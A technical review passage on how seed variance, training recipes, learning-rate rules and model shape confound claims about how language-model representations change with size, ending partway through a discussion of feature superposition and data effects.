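Developers rarely repeat expensive runs. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7B models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the models' final accuracy on five benchmarks. The last column shows how large the true gap between two model sizes would have to be for one run at each size to give the right order 95% of the time, if both sizes varied equally.

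| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation (points) | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.75 | 4.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.04 | 4.7 |

The standard deviation across the same ten models differs by a factor of 17 between benchmarks, so no single number describes seed variation for "a 7B model". Scores vary most on the benchmarks with the fewest questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast across eight seeds of 1.3B models. HellaSwag scores were fairly stable, while other benchmark scores varied widely, even when the data order was fixed.

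*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3B. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences, these runs differed by up to 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of the paper's training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) also uses three seeds, at 1.3B and 3.1B, and notes that such replication is uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods.

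Three runs are enough to reveal a serious problem but give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten runs.

All these studies of models above 1B measured losses or benchmark scores, and repeated measurements of representations are harder to find. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports the CKA between every pair of layers in a model after 10 billion tokens of training, for three seeds. The values differed across seeds by 0.014 to 0.020 on average, so the pattern of similarity between layers was very stable. Results from a probe for one category could still vary more, because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

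For a model with only one run, the variation between its last few checkpoints may be a useful substitute for the variation between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on ten 1B models and found that noise between checkpoints correlated strongly with noise from starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86). The result concerns benchmarks, but researchers could use PolyPythias to check whether it also holds for probes. At 1B, they could estimate the variation between runs directly from DataDecide's repeated runs. Pooling the within-corpus variation across corpora would give a much more precise standard deviation than any single set of three runs.

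### Why variation at 410M may not carry over to 70B

Variation between seeds changes with model size, and whether it grows or shrinks depends on the measure. The standard deviation from the ten 410M models is therefore not a reliable error bar at 12B or 70B.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the output probabilities of five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The seeds grew apart early in training, then those of the larger models slowly became more alike again. Seeds of the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started. Predictions of rare words and of nouns, verbs and adjectives differed most across seeds, so a probe for facts about obscure people may vary more across seeds than one for common grammar.

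Attention heads show the opposite trend. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer model and five copies of each 12-layer model. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. Heads differed more between copies in deeper models, especially in the middle layers. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The activation vectors, which most probes take as input, were much more stable than the heads.

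The timing of training stages also varied most across runs at 410M, the largest PolyPythias size. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to divide each run into stages. The first change of stage came at step 2,000 in every 160M run. At 410M, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, even excluding the two unstable runs.

For larger models, researchers can at least calculate how much seed variation would explain a result. In Manek's retest, AUROC fell by 0.102 between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.037, two sizes with no real difference would show a gap that large one time in twenty. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for this probe at 7B, so seed variation could still explain the drop.

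Wu and Wei's truth probes give indirect evidence that results vary less between training runs. On all seven Qwen2.5 models they tested, the probe's error was within 0.012 of the fitted curve. If the standard deviation across seeds were 0.03 at every size, the chance of such a close fit would be under 1%. Retraining the model therefore probably has little effect on this probe's error when the probe has a million labels, but the same can't be assumed for Manek's probe, whose scores vary irregularly across the same family.

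## Experiments that change training while size stays fixed

Retraining a model with a new seed shows how much a measurement varies by chance. Researchers have to change the training recipe while keeping model size fixed to find out how much the recipe contributes. Such experiments measure γ, the effect of a confounder on the score, in the formula β + γδ for an estimated slope. Most of the experiments below concern geometry rather than probes.

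### How far effective rank moves at one size

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 18 versions of a model on the Pile at each of six sizes, from 4M to 75M parameters. They varied the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences, weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5, the learning rate and its final value, and the amount of text from 8 to 128 billion tokens. For each model, they calculated the effective rank of the unembedding as a percentage of its largest possible value.

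All six sizes have six layers, so the models grow only in width, from 64 to 768. The paper describes its parameter counts as excluding embeddings, but by the formula 12 × depth × width², six layers of width 64 hold only about 0.3M parameters, so the 4M stated for the smallest model probably includes an embedding table. Without embeddings, the largest model is about 144 times the size of the smallest, rather than the 19 times implied by the stated counts.

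| Comparison | Effective rank (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4M and 75M, same recipe | 48.7 and 84.6 | 36 |
| 28M and 75M, same recipe | 74.4 and 84.6 | 10 |
| 4M models with losses around 6.5 | 10 to 80 | 70 |
| 28M models with losses near 5 | 40 to 80 | 40 |
| 28M, separate or shared input and output embeddings | 74.4 and 81.0 | 7 |
| 28M, three activation functions | 72.9 to 77.2 | 4 |
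| 28M, trained on the Pile or on C4 (web text) | 74.4 and 75.0 | 1 |

At both 4M and 28M, changing only the training settings changes effective rank more than varying model size across the whole range under one recipe. A researcher who happened to compare a 4M model with an effective rank of 80% to a 28M model with an effective rank of 40% would conclude that effective rank halves as models grow.

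Batch size had one of the largest effects. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in a small batch, a few very common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the unembedding in similar directions. Larger batches average over more text, which weakens this effect. However, every model in this comparison trained on 8 billion tokens, so larger batches also meant fewer updates, and the experiment does not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of fewer updates. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a batch of 32 gives about 122,000 updates and a batch of 512 about 7,600.

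The effect of training length is even less certain. Models trained on more text had higher effective rank, but Kulkarni and colleagues also raised the batch size from 32 at 8 billion tokens to 512 at 128 billion, to limit the number of updates. Larger batches also raise effective rank, so the extra text may have contributed little.

Weaker weight decay lowered effective rank, but the 4M and 8M models predicted text best with weak decay. The learning rate had little effect, although ending it at 10% of its peak, rather than at 1% or zero, gave a higher effective rank and worse predictions.

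Batch size mattered much less in the larger models. Losing half the available directions means losing 32 at width 64 but 384 at width 768, which may require a much stronger effect from training. The training recipe can therefore change the slope of a size trend as well as its level. The trend is steep with small batches, because the small models collapse, and flatter with large batches, because every size has a high effective rank.

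These results are mostly about weights, while most claims about representations are about activations. The effective rank of the final layer's activations barely changed with batch size, though it rose with strong weight decay. Differences in batch size are therefore less of a concern when measuring final-layer activations, at least in models this small. Kulkarni and colleagues did not measure the middle layers.

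They also provide an example of size as a confounder. Across all 108 models, the effective rank of the activations had a rank correlation of 0.77 with loss. After a linear adjustment for model size and training tokens, the correlation was −0.01. Using an adjustment based on a scaling law instead gave 0.73, so the result depends on the method of adjustment. Controlling for all the training settings as well gave −0.12.

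Models whose unembedding had a higher effective rank tended to have lower loss (correlation −0.70). Controlling for training settings weakened the correlation to −0.13 in one of the paper's analyses and −0.26 in another. Among the 75M models alone, the correlation with controls was −0.48, but that estimate comes from 18 models and four or five control variables.

Training settings can also change how much a model's predictions worsen when it is stored in fewer bits. Some 4M models trained with weak weight decay predicted text well at full precision but got much worse after rounding.

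### Does low rank make small models get worse?

Biderman and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia models got worse at predicting the last words of passages late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that loss on the training distribution rose too, and called this saturation. Pythia 160M's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 79.6% at its best checkpoint to 73.4% at its last. Godey and colleagues also found that the smaller models' final checkpoints did about 8% worse than predicted by a scaling law fitted to the models from 410M upwards.

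Their explanation begins with width. Suppose a table lists a model's token scores, with one row per context and one column per token. The unembedding computes these scores from the final activation vector, so the table's rank cannot exceed the model's width. If accurate prediction needs a table of higher rank, a narrow model cannot produce it, however well it is trained. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

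Godey and colleagues tested the limit directly by freezing several pretrained models and training new unembeddings of restricted rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also used counts of five-token sequences to estimate how many directions natural language needs. One or two thousand directions halved the approximation error, but making it negligible took 10,000 to 15,000.

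A model's width stays the same throughout training, so width alone cannot explain why a model improves and then gets worse. To look for an explanation, Godey and colleagues tracked the unembedding during training. In the smaller models, its singular values became steadily more even, then a few abruptly became much larger than the rest. At around the same time, the final-layer vectors began to point in similar directions and the loss rose. This collapse did not occur in the larger models. They concluded that models less than about 1,000 wide tend to develop degenerate representations late in training.

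The claim that this threshold depends on size relied on one suite. In Pythia, the threshold falls between the 160M model (768 wide) and the 410M model (1,024 wide). These models also differ in depth and learning rate, and the 160M model was trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter.

To test whether saturation is general, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia 14M. They also trained a version on less text with a smaller batch size.

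| Model | Effective rank during training | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | Drops sharply near the end | Rises |
| OLMo-14M, same conditions | Does not collapse | Does not rise |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch of 32 | Falls gradually to a much lower level | Does not rise |

The first OLMo-14M model shows that training a narrow model for a very long time does not always make it worse, and the second shows that low effective rank is not enough to cause saturation. The rest of the suite supports both points, because all 108 models are narrower than 1,000 and Kulkarni and colleagues report no late decline in them, even after extreme overtraining.

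Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank is not *necessary* for saturation. Their experiments do not establish this, because that would take a model that gets worse without a collapse in rank, and none of their models got worse. Pythia 410M might be such a model. Godey and colleagues say that loss rose in models "up to 410M parameters", but that rank collapsed only in smaller ones. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 410M model's loss rose.

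Effective rank fell abruptly in Pythia 14M but gradually in the low-rank OLMo model, so a narrower version of the original explanation, that a sudden collapse in rank harms a model, might still be right. The experiment with frozen models is also unaffected, because a narrow unembedding can limit how good a model gets without causing it to decline later.

The one architectural difference between Pythia 14M and its OLMo counterpart is the order of operations inside each layer. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward blocks take the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. In the OLMo model, the feed-forward block takes what the attention block has produced. Other developers had advised against Pythia's arrangement for models below 6B parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues found a much larger top singular value in Pythia 14M, and they suspect that the arrangement contributes to saturation.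 Training both layer designs in the same software, with several seeds each, would test this directly.

These results concern very small models. The OLMo suite stops at 75M, so it has no counterpart to Pythia 160M, whose falling benchmark scores Godey and colleagues reported.

Jeong found that the average cosine similarity between unrelated sentences falls as models get larger. Godey and colleagues also calculated average cosine similarity in every layer of GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Gemma models, and most layers had a fairly high value regardless of size. In the last layer it was either close to zero or very high, and in the small Pythia models it jumped during training. The measure can therefore change greatly in a single model while its size stays fixed. In Kulkarni and colleagues' suite, where the recipe varied in the same ways at every size, final-layer similarity fell as models grew, which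 supports the direction of Jeong's trend, but only below 75M parameters.

### Comparing models in different phases of training

Li and colleagues tracked last-layer activations through pretraining in Pythia models from 160M to 12B and in OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and saved the vector at the last token. They calculated RankMe, a version of effective rank that uses the variance along each direction instead of the singular value. Variances are proportional to squared singular values, so RankMe gives more weight to the dominant directions. For singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1, ordinary effective rank is 2.6 and RankMe is 1.3. Values from Li and colleagues are therefore not directly comparable with those from Kulkarni and colleagues.

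RankMe went through the same three phases in both families:

1. While the learning rate was rising, the activations quickly collapsed onto a few directions.
2. They then spread out again, and RankMe rose by a factor of two to three. During this phase, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data.
3. Finally, variance became concentrated in the leading directions and RankMe fell. Most of the improvement on factual questions came in this phase.

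OLMo 2 7B may have begun a further round of expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple model, in which a linear layer produces the features and a second matrix turns them into token scores. The model first separates the common tokens, and its features then spread out as it becomes more confident about them. When it starts learning the rare tokens, it has no spare directions, so it reuses the strongest ones. The phases appeared only when some tokens were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. When either condition was removed, the features expanded steadily instead. Both conditions hold in every model in this report, which may be why the phases occur at so many sizes.

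Suppose a small and a large model follow the same path during training, with RankMe rising from 100 to 250 and then falling to 180, and the small model has finished all three phases. The large model would appear to use 39% more directions than the small one if its developer stopped training at the peak, or 44% fewer if the developer stopped at the start of the expansion, even though size has no effect on RankMe in this example.

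A two- to threefold change in RankMe is large compared with what width could plausibly contribute, since RankMe cannot exceed the width, which grows only 2.5-fold from Pythia 1B to 12B. Developers often train the models in a released family on very different amounts of text, as with Gemma 3 1B and 12B, so their final checkpoints could easily be in different phases of training.

Models of different sizes can also be in different phases after training on the same number of tokens. In van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs, the 410M models first changed training stage about nine times later, on average, than the 160M models. The safest comparison uses the whole curve at each size, for instance by comparing the peaks. If a family has no public checkpoints, a researcher can't tell which phase a released model is in.

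Lower RankMe also correlated with higher accuracy on science questions as training progressed. The correlations were between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia sizes from 1B to 12B, and −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. But successive checkpoints of one run are not independent. Any two quantities that mostly change in one direction over time will correlate, so the very small p-values that Li and colleagues report overstate the evidence for a link.

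One of their tests is a reason for caution about what RankMe measures. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance reduced Pythia 1B's accuracy on the science questions from 0.838 to 0.225, while removing those ten left it at 0.849. The answers therefore depended on many lower-variance directions, to which RankMe gives little weight. A lower RankMe value in a larger model would not show that the model represents less information, or that it represents the same information more efficiently.

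### Post-training can move geometry in either direction

Li and colleagues also measured RankMe through the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

| Stage | How it trains the model | RankMe |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | On example answers | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | On pairs of better and worse answers | Rises |
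| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | By rewarding answers that a program can check | Falls |

Suppose one company's 8B instruct model has had only fine-tuning and DPO, while another's 70B model has also had reinforcement learning. If these effects are general, post-training would lower the larger model's RankMe relative to the smaller one's, even if size had no effect. Comparing base models avoids this problem.

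The three stages all come from one 8B model, trained in a fixed order, so it is unclear how reinforcement learning would affect a model that had not been through DPO first. The directions fit changes in behaviour. On competition mathematics problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning for 2,400 steps did better than its DPO starting point when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. It seems to have become more reliable at reaching solutions it could already find, while trying a narrower range of them.

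The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on how long pretraining lasted. Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on two different sets of conversations and had another model compare the answers. The version trained on the less relevant set won 14% of comparisons when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint with less pretraining, and 9% when it started from one with more. They take this as a sign that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. Small released models are often pretrained on far more tokens per parameter than large ones, so the same post-training might affect them differently.

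### Width and depth at the same parameter count

In most released families width and depth grow together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a suite of 22 models designed to separate them. The models fall into five groups, at about 50M, 100M, 500M, 1B and 2B parameters. Each group contains models of several shapes, and across the suite width ranges from 256 to 3,072 and depth from 3 to 80 layers. Every model trained on 350 billion tokens, with a checkpoint saved every 2 billion.

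They studied loss, not representations. At equal training compute, deeper models predicted text better, although they took longer to train on ordinary software. McLeish and colleagues then estimated how the best parameter count grows with compute, using

best parameter count = constant × compute^exponent

They fitted the exponent in two ways, using either the models with the lowest loss at each level of compute or a formula for the loss of all models.

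| Checkpoints used | Exponent from the best models | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| First 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

The same suite gives exponents of 0.458 and 0.799. With 100 times the compute, the recommended model is about 8 times larger under the first exponent and about 40 times larger under the second. The formula is much less sensitive than the other method, but the two methods give different results in most rows. If the choice of checkpoints matters this much for loss, one of the most precise measurements available, it could matter at least as much for a probe.

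Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) did measure something inside the models in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. They trained 152 shapes at twelve fixed parameter counts from 0.3M to 50M. For each model, they calculated how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input and how much the responses to different input coordinates overlap, then combined the two into one number, F.

F varied with shape even at a fixed parameter count, so parameter count alone does not determine it. The relation between F and loss also changed with size. From 10M parameters upwards, shapes with lower F also had lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95 within every group. At 1M and 1.6M parameters, the correlations were slightly negative (−0.19 and −0.06).

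In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the best depth rose from 6 layers at 0.3M parameters to 40 at 50M. A researcher who picks the best-performing model at each size will therefore get a series in which depth rises much faster than width. Sun and colleagues matched models by parameter count but not by compute, and they did not tune the training settings for each depth, so the best depths may partly reflect how well the same settings suit deep models.

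*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that in very wide or very deep image classifiers, a long run of layers had nearly the same representation. These layers passed along a single dominant direction of variance. The representations in this block differed between trained networks, but outside it, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations.

The blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, so the same network might have a block after training on a small dataset but not a large one. A chart of similarity against parameter count would then combine the effects of size and data. The blocks also illustrate a weakness of CKA, which can be close to 1 for two layers that share one dominant direction and little else. Wide and deep networks with equal overall accuracy made different kinds of mistakes, so matching models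 on capability would not make them alike.

*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) compared wide and narrow networks with the same test accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the wide network's features did substantially better on a new task. This suggests that the extra width holds information that the original task does not need. But extra width can help a classifier even when the network is untrained, so the comparison needs an untrained baseline at each width.

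### Why the learning-rate rule matters

Width also changes how a given learning rate affects a network. Most language models train with a version of the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. A unit in a hidden layer adds up inputs from all n units in the layer below. The updates to its weights tend to push this total in the same direction, so together they change it by about n × η. When width rises from 512 to 5,120, η has to fall tenfold to keep this change the same size.

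The input embedding table works differently because the model looks up one row for each token without summing, so each number in the row changes by about η per step at any width. If the developer uses one learning rate for the whole network, the token embeddings in the 5,120-wide model change only a tenth as much per step as those in the 512-wide model. Under ordinary rules, some features may therefore change less during training in wider networks. A probe on an early layer might pick up this difference, and a researcher could mistake it for a general effect of size.

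The maximal update parametrization, or μP, published by Greg Yang and colleagues in 2021, avoids this by giving each kind of matrix its own rule. With Adam, the learning rate for hidden matrices falls in proportion to 1/width, while the rate for the embedding table stays constant. Activations in every layer then change at about the same speed whatever the width. Developers mainly use μP to find a good learning rate on a small model and keep it for a large one. For research on representations, its advantage is that widening a network doesn't also slow learning in some of its parts.

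Each Pythia model uses a single peak learning rate for all its parameters. From the 70M model to the 12B, width rises tenfold and the peak rate falls by a factor of 8.3, so the 12B model's embeddings probably changed much less per step than the 70M's. In Kulkarni and colleagues' suite, width rises 12-fold but the learning rate falls only by a factor of 2.8. The change in learning speed that accompanies an increase in width therefore differs between the two suites. Its effect on a given measurement has to be tested. At a fixed size, effective rank hardly changed with the learning rate, but probe results may change more.

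In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths under a learning rule that allows every width to learn features. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had almost the same loss, predictions and internal representations. On harder tasks, including language modelling, differences grew as training continued. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks did not match the performance of one wide network, so random variation between runs explained only part of the difference. These results suggest that extra width changes representations less than ordinary comparisons might imply, until the narrower networks fall behind later in training.

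The original μP rules cover width but not depth, so a learning rate that suits a 6-layer model may not suit one with 40. McLeish and colleagues used a scheme meant to carry settings across both widths and depths. They also repeated all their runs at half the learning rate for 100 billion tokens. A researcher can therefore run the same probe on two models that differ only in learning rate and compare the difference in results with the difference between model sizes.

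### Separating model size from training length

In a compute-optimal suite, the effects of size and training length are hard to separate. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out why for loss. The usual scaling law is

L(N, D) = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the loss that remains however large both become. If every model trains on k tokens per parameter, D equals kN. When α and β are equal, the law becomes

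L(N) = (A + B × k^(−α)) × N^(−α) + E

The data then determine only the sum in brackets. Any increase in A can be offset by a decrease in B, so we cannot tell from the fit how much of the improvement came from size.

In practice the exponents differ slightly: α is 0.34 and β is 0.28 in a well-known estimate. If tokens grow in proportion to model size, making the model ten times larger cuts the first term by 54% and the second by 48%. The two curves are so similar that a little noise in the losses can completely change the estimated split between the terms.

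Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models of 5M to 77M parameters. Predictions for held-out models were better in 97.3% of comparisons when they were based on sets of runs in which tokens did not rise in proportion to size. The team also applied a simple test for sufficient variety to 24 published designs, and 13 failed. DataDecide failed because its finished models all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so comparing them cannot reliably separate the effects of size and training length.

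The mathematics concerns loss, but the same problem arises for any measure that varies with model size and training tokens along similar curves. Wu and Wei's probe error may be such a measure, since it fell with both model size and training steps. Fitting a joint law for probe error would require several training lengths at each size.

Gemstones could supply models of the same size trained for different lengths of time. McLeish and colleagues took checkpoints every 10 billion tokens, up to 100 billion, and trained each a little further while lowering the learning rate to zero. This produced finished rather than interrupted models, trained on anywhere from about 5 tokens per parameter at 2B parameters to over 2,000 at 50M. A probe fitted to all of them could estimate the effects of width, depth and training length together, though only for models of up to 2B parameters and only on one training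 corpus.

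## Feature entanglement and model width

Based on the theory of superposition, many researchers expect larger models to keep features more separate, because a model's width limits how far apart a given number of feature directions can be.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer of width two has to store three features. Their directions can be 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the original feature strengths. If two features are active, each with strength 1, the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as for an empty input.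 The arrangement works well only when features are rarely active together.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this example and a smaller one, in which two features take opposite ends of a single dimension. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p² when they share the dimension and p when one feature is dropped and the other has the dimension to itself. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

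Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training finds such arrangements, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their networks squeezed a list of feature values f into a narrower vector and then reconstructed it:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a bias that can cancel small errors. Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were active and how much each one counted in the loss. In the trained networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented. The directions of the features that shared dimensions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Which features overlapped therefore depended on the data and the loss as well as on the width.

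### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Larger models are less entangled" could mean that the average overlap between directions falls as models get wider, that larger models store more features, or that a particular feature becomes easier to isolate, and none of these implies the others.

Average overlap reveals almost nothing about the number of features. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared cosine is

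(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

At width 512, the minimum is 0.00193 for 50,000 features and 0.00195 for 500,000, so storing ten times as many features raises it by less than 1%.

A feature can also have a low average overlap with other features and still be very similar to a few of them. If ten of the other 49,999 features have a cosine of 0.6 with "anger", they add only 0.00007 to the mean squared cosine between "anger" and the other features. Those ten matter to a researcher who wants to change anger without changing fear, because "fear" may be among them.

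How easily a feature can be isolated depends on how many others are active at the same time. If a linear probe reads one feature while k others are active at strength 1 in random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/m), where m is the model's width. With 20 other features active, that is 0.20 at width 512 and 0.06 at width 5,120. If 200 others are active in the wider model, it is 0.20 again.

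Comparisons between model widths also depend on the kind of probe. When two rare features share one dimension, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance. A wider model that gives each feature its own dimension would score much higher on a linear probe, even though the narrow model could already separate the features.

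Greater width also doesn't always reduce crowding. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, compares two models with the same parameter count, one of them twice as wide and a quarter as deep. The wider model has half as many activation dimensions in total. If both models learn the same features and spread them evenly over their layers, the wider one has to store twice as many features per dimension. Katta concludes that the superposition hypothesis and the idea that equally good models learn the same features cannot both be fully right. The argument assumes that each feature belongs to one layer and that models pack features as tightly as theory allows, and both assumptions may be false. But it shows that the expected effect of width depends on whether depth or parameter count stays fixed.

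### Strong superposition and the 1/m trend

The most detailed account of how overlap changes with width is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which adapts the toy model to explain why a model's loss falls as a power of its size. The largest runs used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

Changing the weight decay made it possible to control superposition separately from the data. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, which left weak superposition. A reversed version pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the model kept all its features and their vectors had to overlap, which produced strong superposition.

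With weak superposition, most of the loss came from features the model had dropped, so how quickly the loss fell with width m depended on how quickly feature frequencies declined. With strong superposition, the loss came mainly from overlap between features. When feature j is active, the readout for feature i picks up an error proportional to the overlap of their directions. The squared error therefore scales with the squared overlap, which is about 1/m. For three very different frequency distributions, the loss fell as m to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than the rest.

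At the same width, toy models with stronger superposition also had lower loss, so more overlap between features doesn't mean a model is worse. A model with less overlap may have dropped some features altogether.

Liu and colleagues then examined OPT models from 125M to 66B, four sizes of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 72B and Pythia from 70M to 12B. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. Every row had non-zero length and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so they placed all the models in the strong-superposition regime. The mean squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They described these data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

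### Random directions give the same trend

Random directions would also give a mean squared cosine of 1/m. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, their cosine is the other vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/m.

The table compares this with the lowest possible value for 50,000 directions, about the size of the GPT-2 and Pythia vocabularies.

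| Width | Random directions | Best possible packing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.00195 | 0.00193 | 1% |
| 2,048 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 4% |
| 5,120 | 0.00020 | 0.00018 | 10% |

As width m increases from 512 to 5,120, the mean squared cosine between directions falls as m^−1.00 for random directions and about m^−1.04 for the best packing. This difference is too small to detect in noisy measurements, so the 1/m trend is very weak evidence that larger models have learned to separate their features.

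Another limitation of the mean squared cosine is that it only measures how many directions the rows use. If the average includes each row's cosine with itself, it equals one divided by the participation ratio of the normalised rows, calculated without subtracting their mean. Swapping the "cat" and "Tuesday" rows would change which words overlap but leave the average the same.

The spread of the overlaps would be a better test. At width 512, the absolute cosines between random directions have a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.027. In a perfectly even packing, they would all be about 0.044, with no spread. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps of the best-represented features in their toy models usually had a smaller spread than those of random vectors. They could run the same test on the language models without new measurements, because they already calculated the mean and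 variance of the absolute cosines to get the mean squared cosine.

These objections do little to weaken the paper's own argument, which requires overlap to fall as 1/m but doesn't require training to be the cause. The paper presents the trend as a general fact of geometry. The objections do apply to anyone who cites the trend as evidence that size disentangles features.

### Whether overlap explains the loss

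Liu and colleagues connect overlap with loss by considering a final activation vector that points exactly along the correct token's direction. Each wrong token then gets a score proportional to its overlap with the correct one. When the overlaps are small, the main width-dependent part of the loss is proportional to the sum of their squares. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m towards a floor set by the unpredictability of the text.

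They tested this by fitting

loss = C / m^α + constant

to all four families on four text datasets. C and α were the same for every model, while each combination of family and dataset had its own constant. The fitted α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave a similar value. Their loss falls with parameter count to the power −0.35, and their parameter count rises with width to the power 2.52, so α is about 0.88.

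In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues accept this as an empirical connection but argue that matching exponents do not identify the mechanism. The measurements assume that tokens are the features and cover only the output matrix, so they give no direct evidence about the intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

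The objection is strong because other mechanisms predict the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which many parameters do the same job with independent errors, so averaging reduces the loss as 1/m. They think this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. They also expect limited depth to cause part of the loss, so the total would fall at a rate near 1/m only if that part fell at a similar rate. Depth generally grows with width in these families, so the fit cannot separate their effects.

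Kulkarni and colleagues came close to testing the overlap explanation at fixed width, using small models. Loss was lower in models whose output matrix used its directions more evenly, but most of that correlation disappeared after they controlled for training settings, so the result gives the explanation little support.

### Changing the data at a fixed size

Data can change a feature's entanglement without any change in width. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, first showed this in a four-layer transformer with a width of four. They trained it on three repeating patterns with four possible sequences each, which gave 12 features for four dimensions. They varied how much less data one pattern supplied than the others, and trained models with ten random seeds on each dataset.

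They defined a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature. The clearest effect was that scarce data made entanglement worse. As the rare pattern supplied more data, the entanglement of its features fell sharply towards the average for the others. They put the natural level for this much compression at about 0.8. The theoretical minimum for the largest overlap among 12 directions in four dimensions is 0.43, and random directions would average about 0.84 on this measure. Even the common features were therefore only slightly less entangled than random directions.

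The larger experiment used the design of OLMo-1B. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean web text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for toxic content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, and the mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

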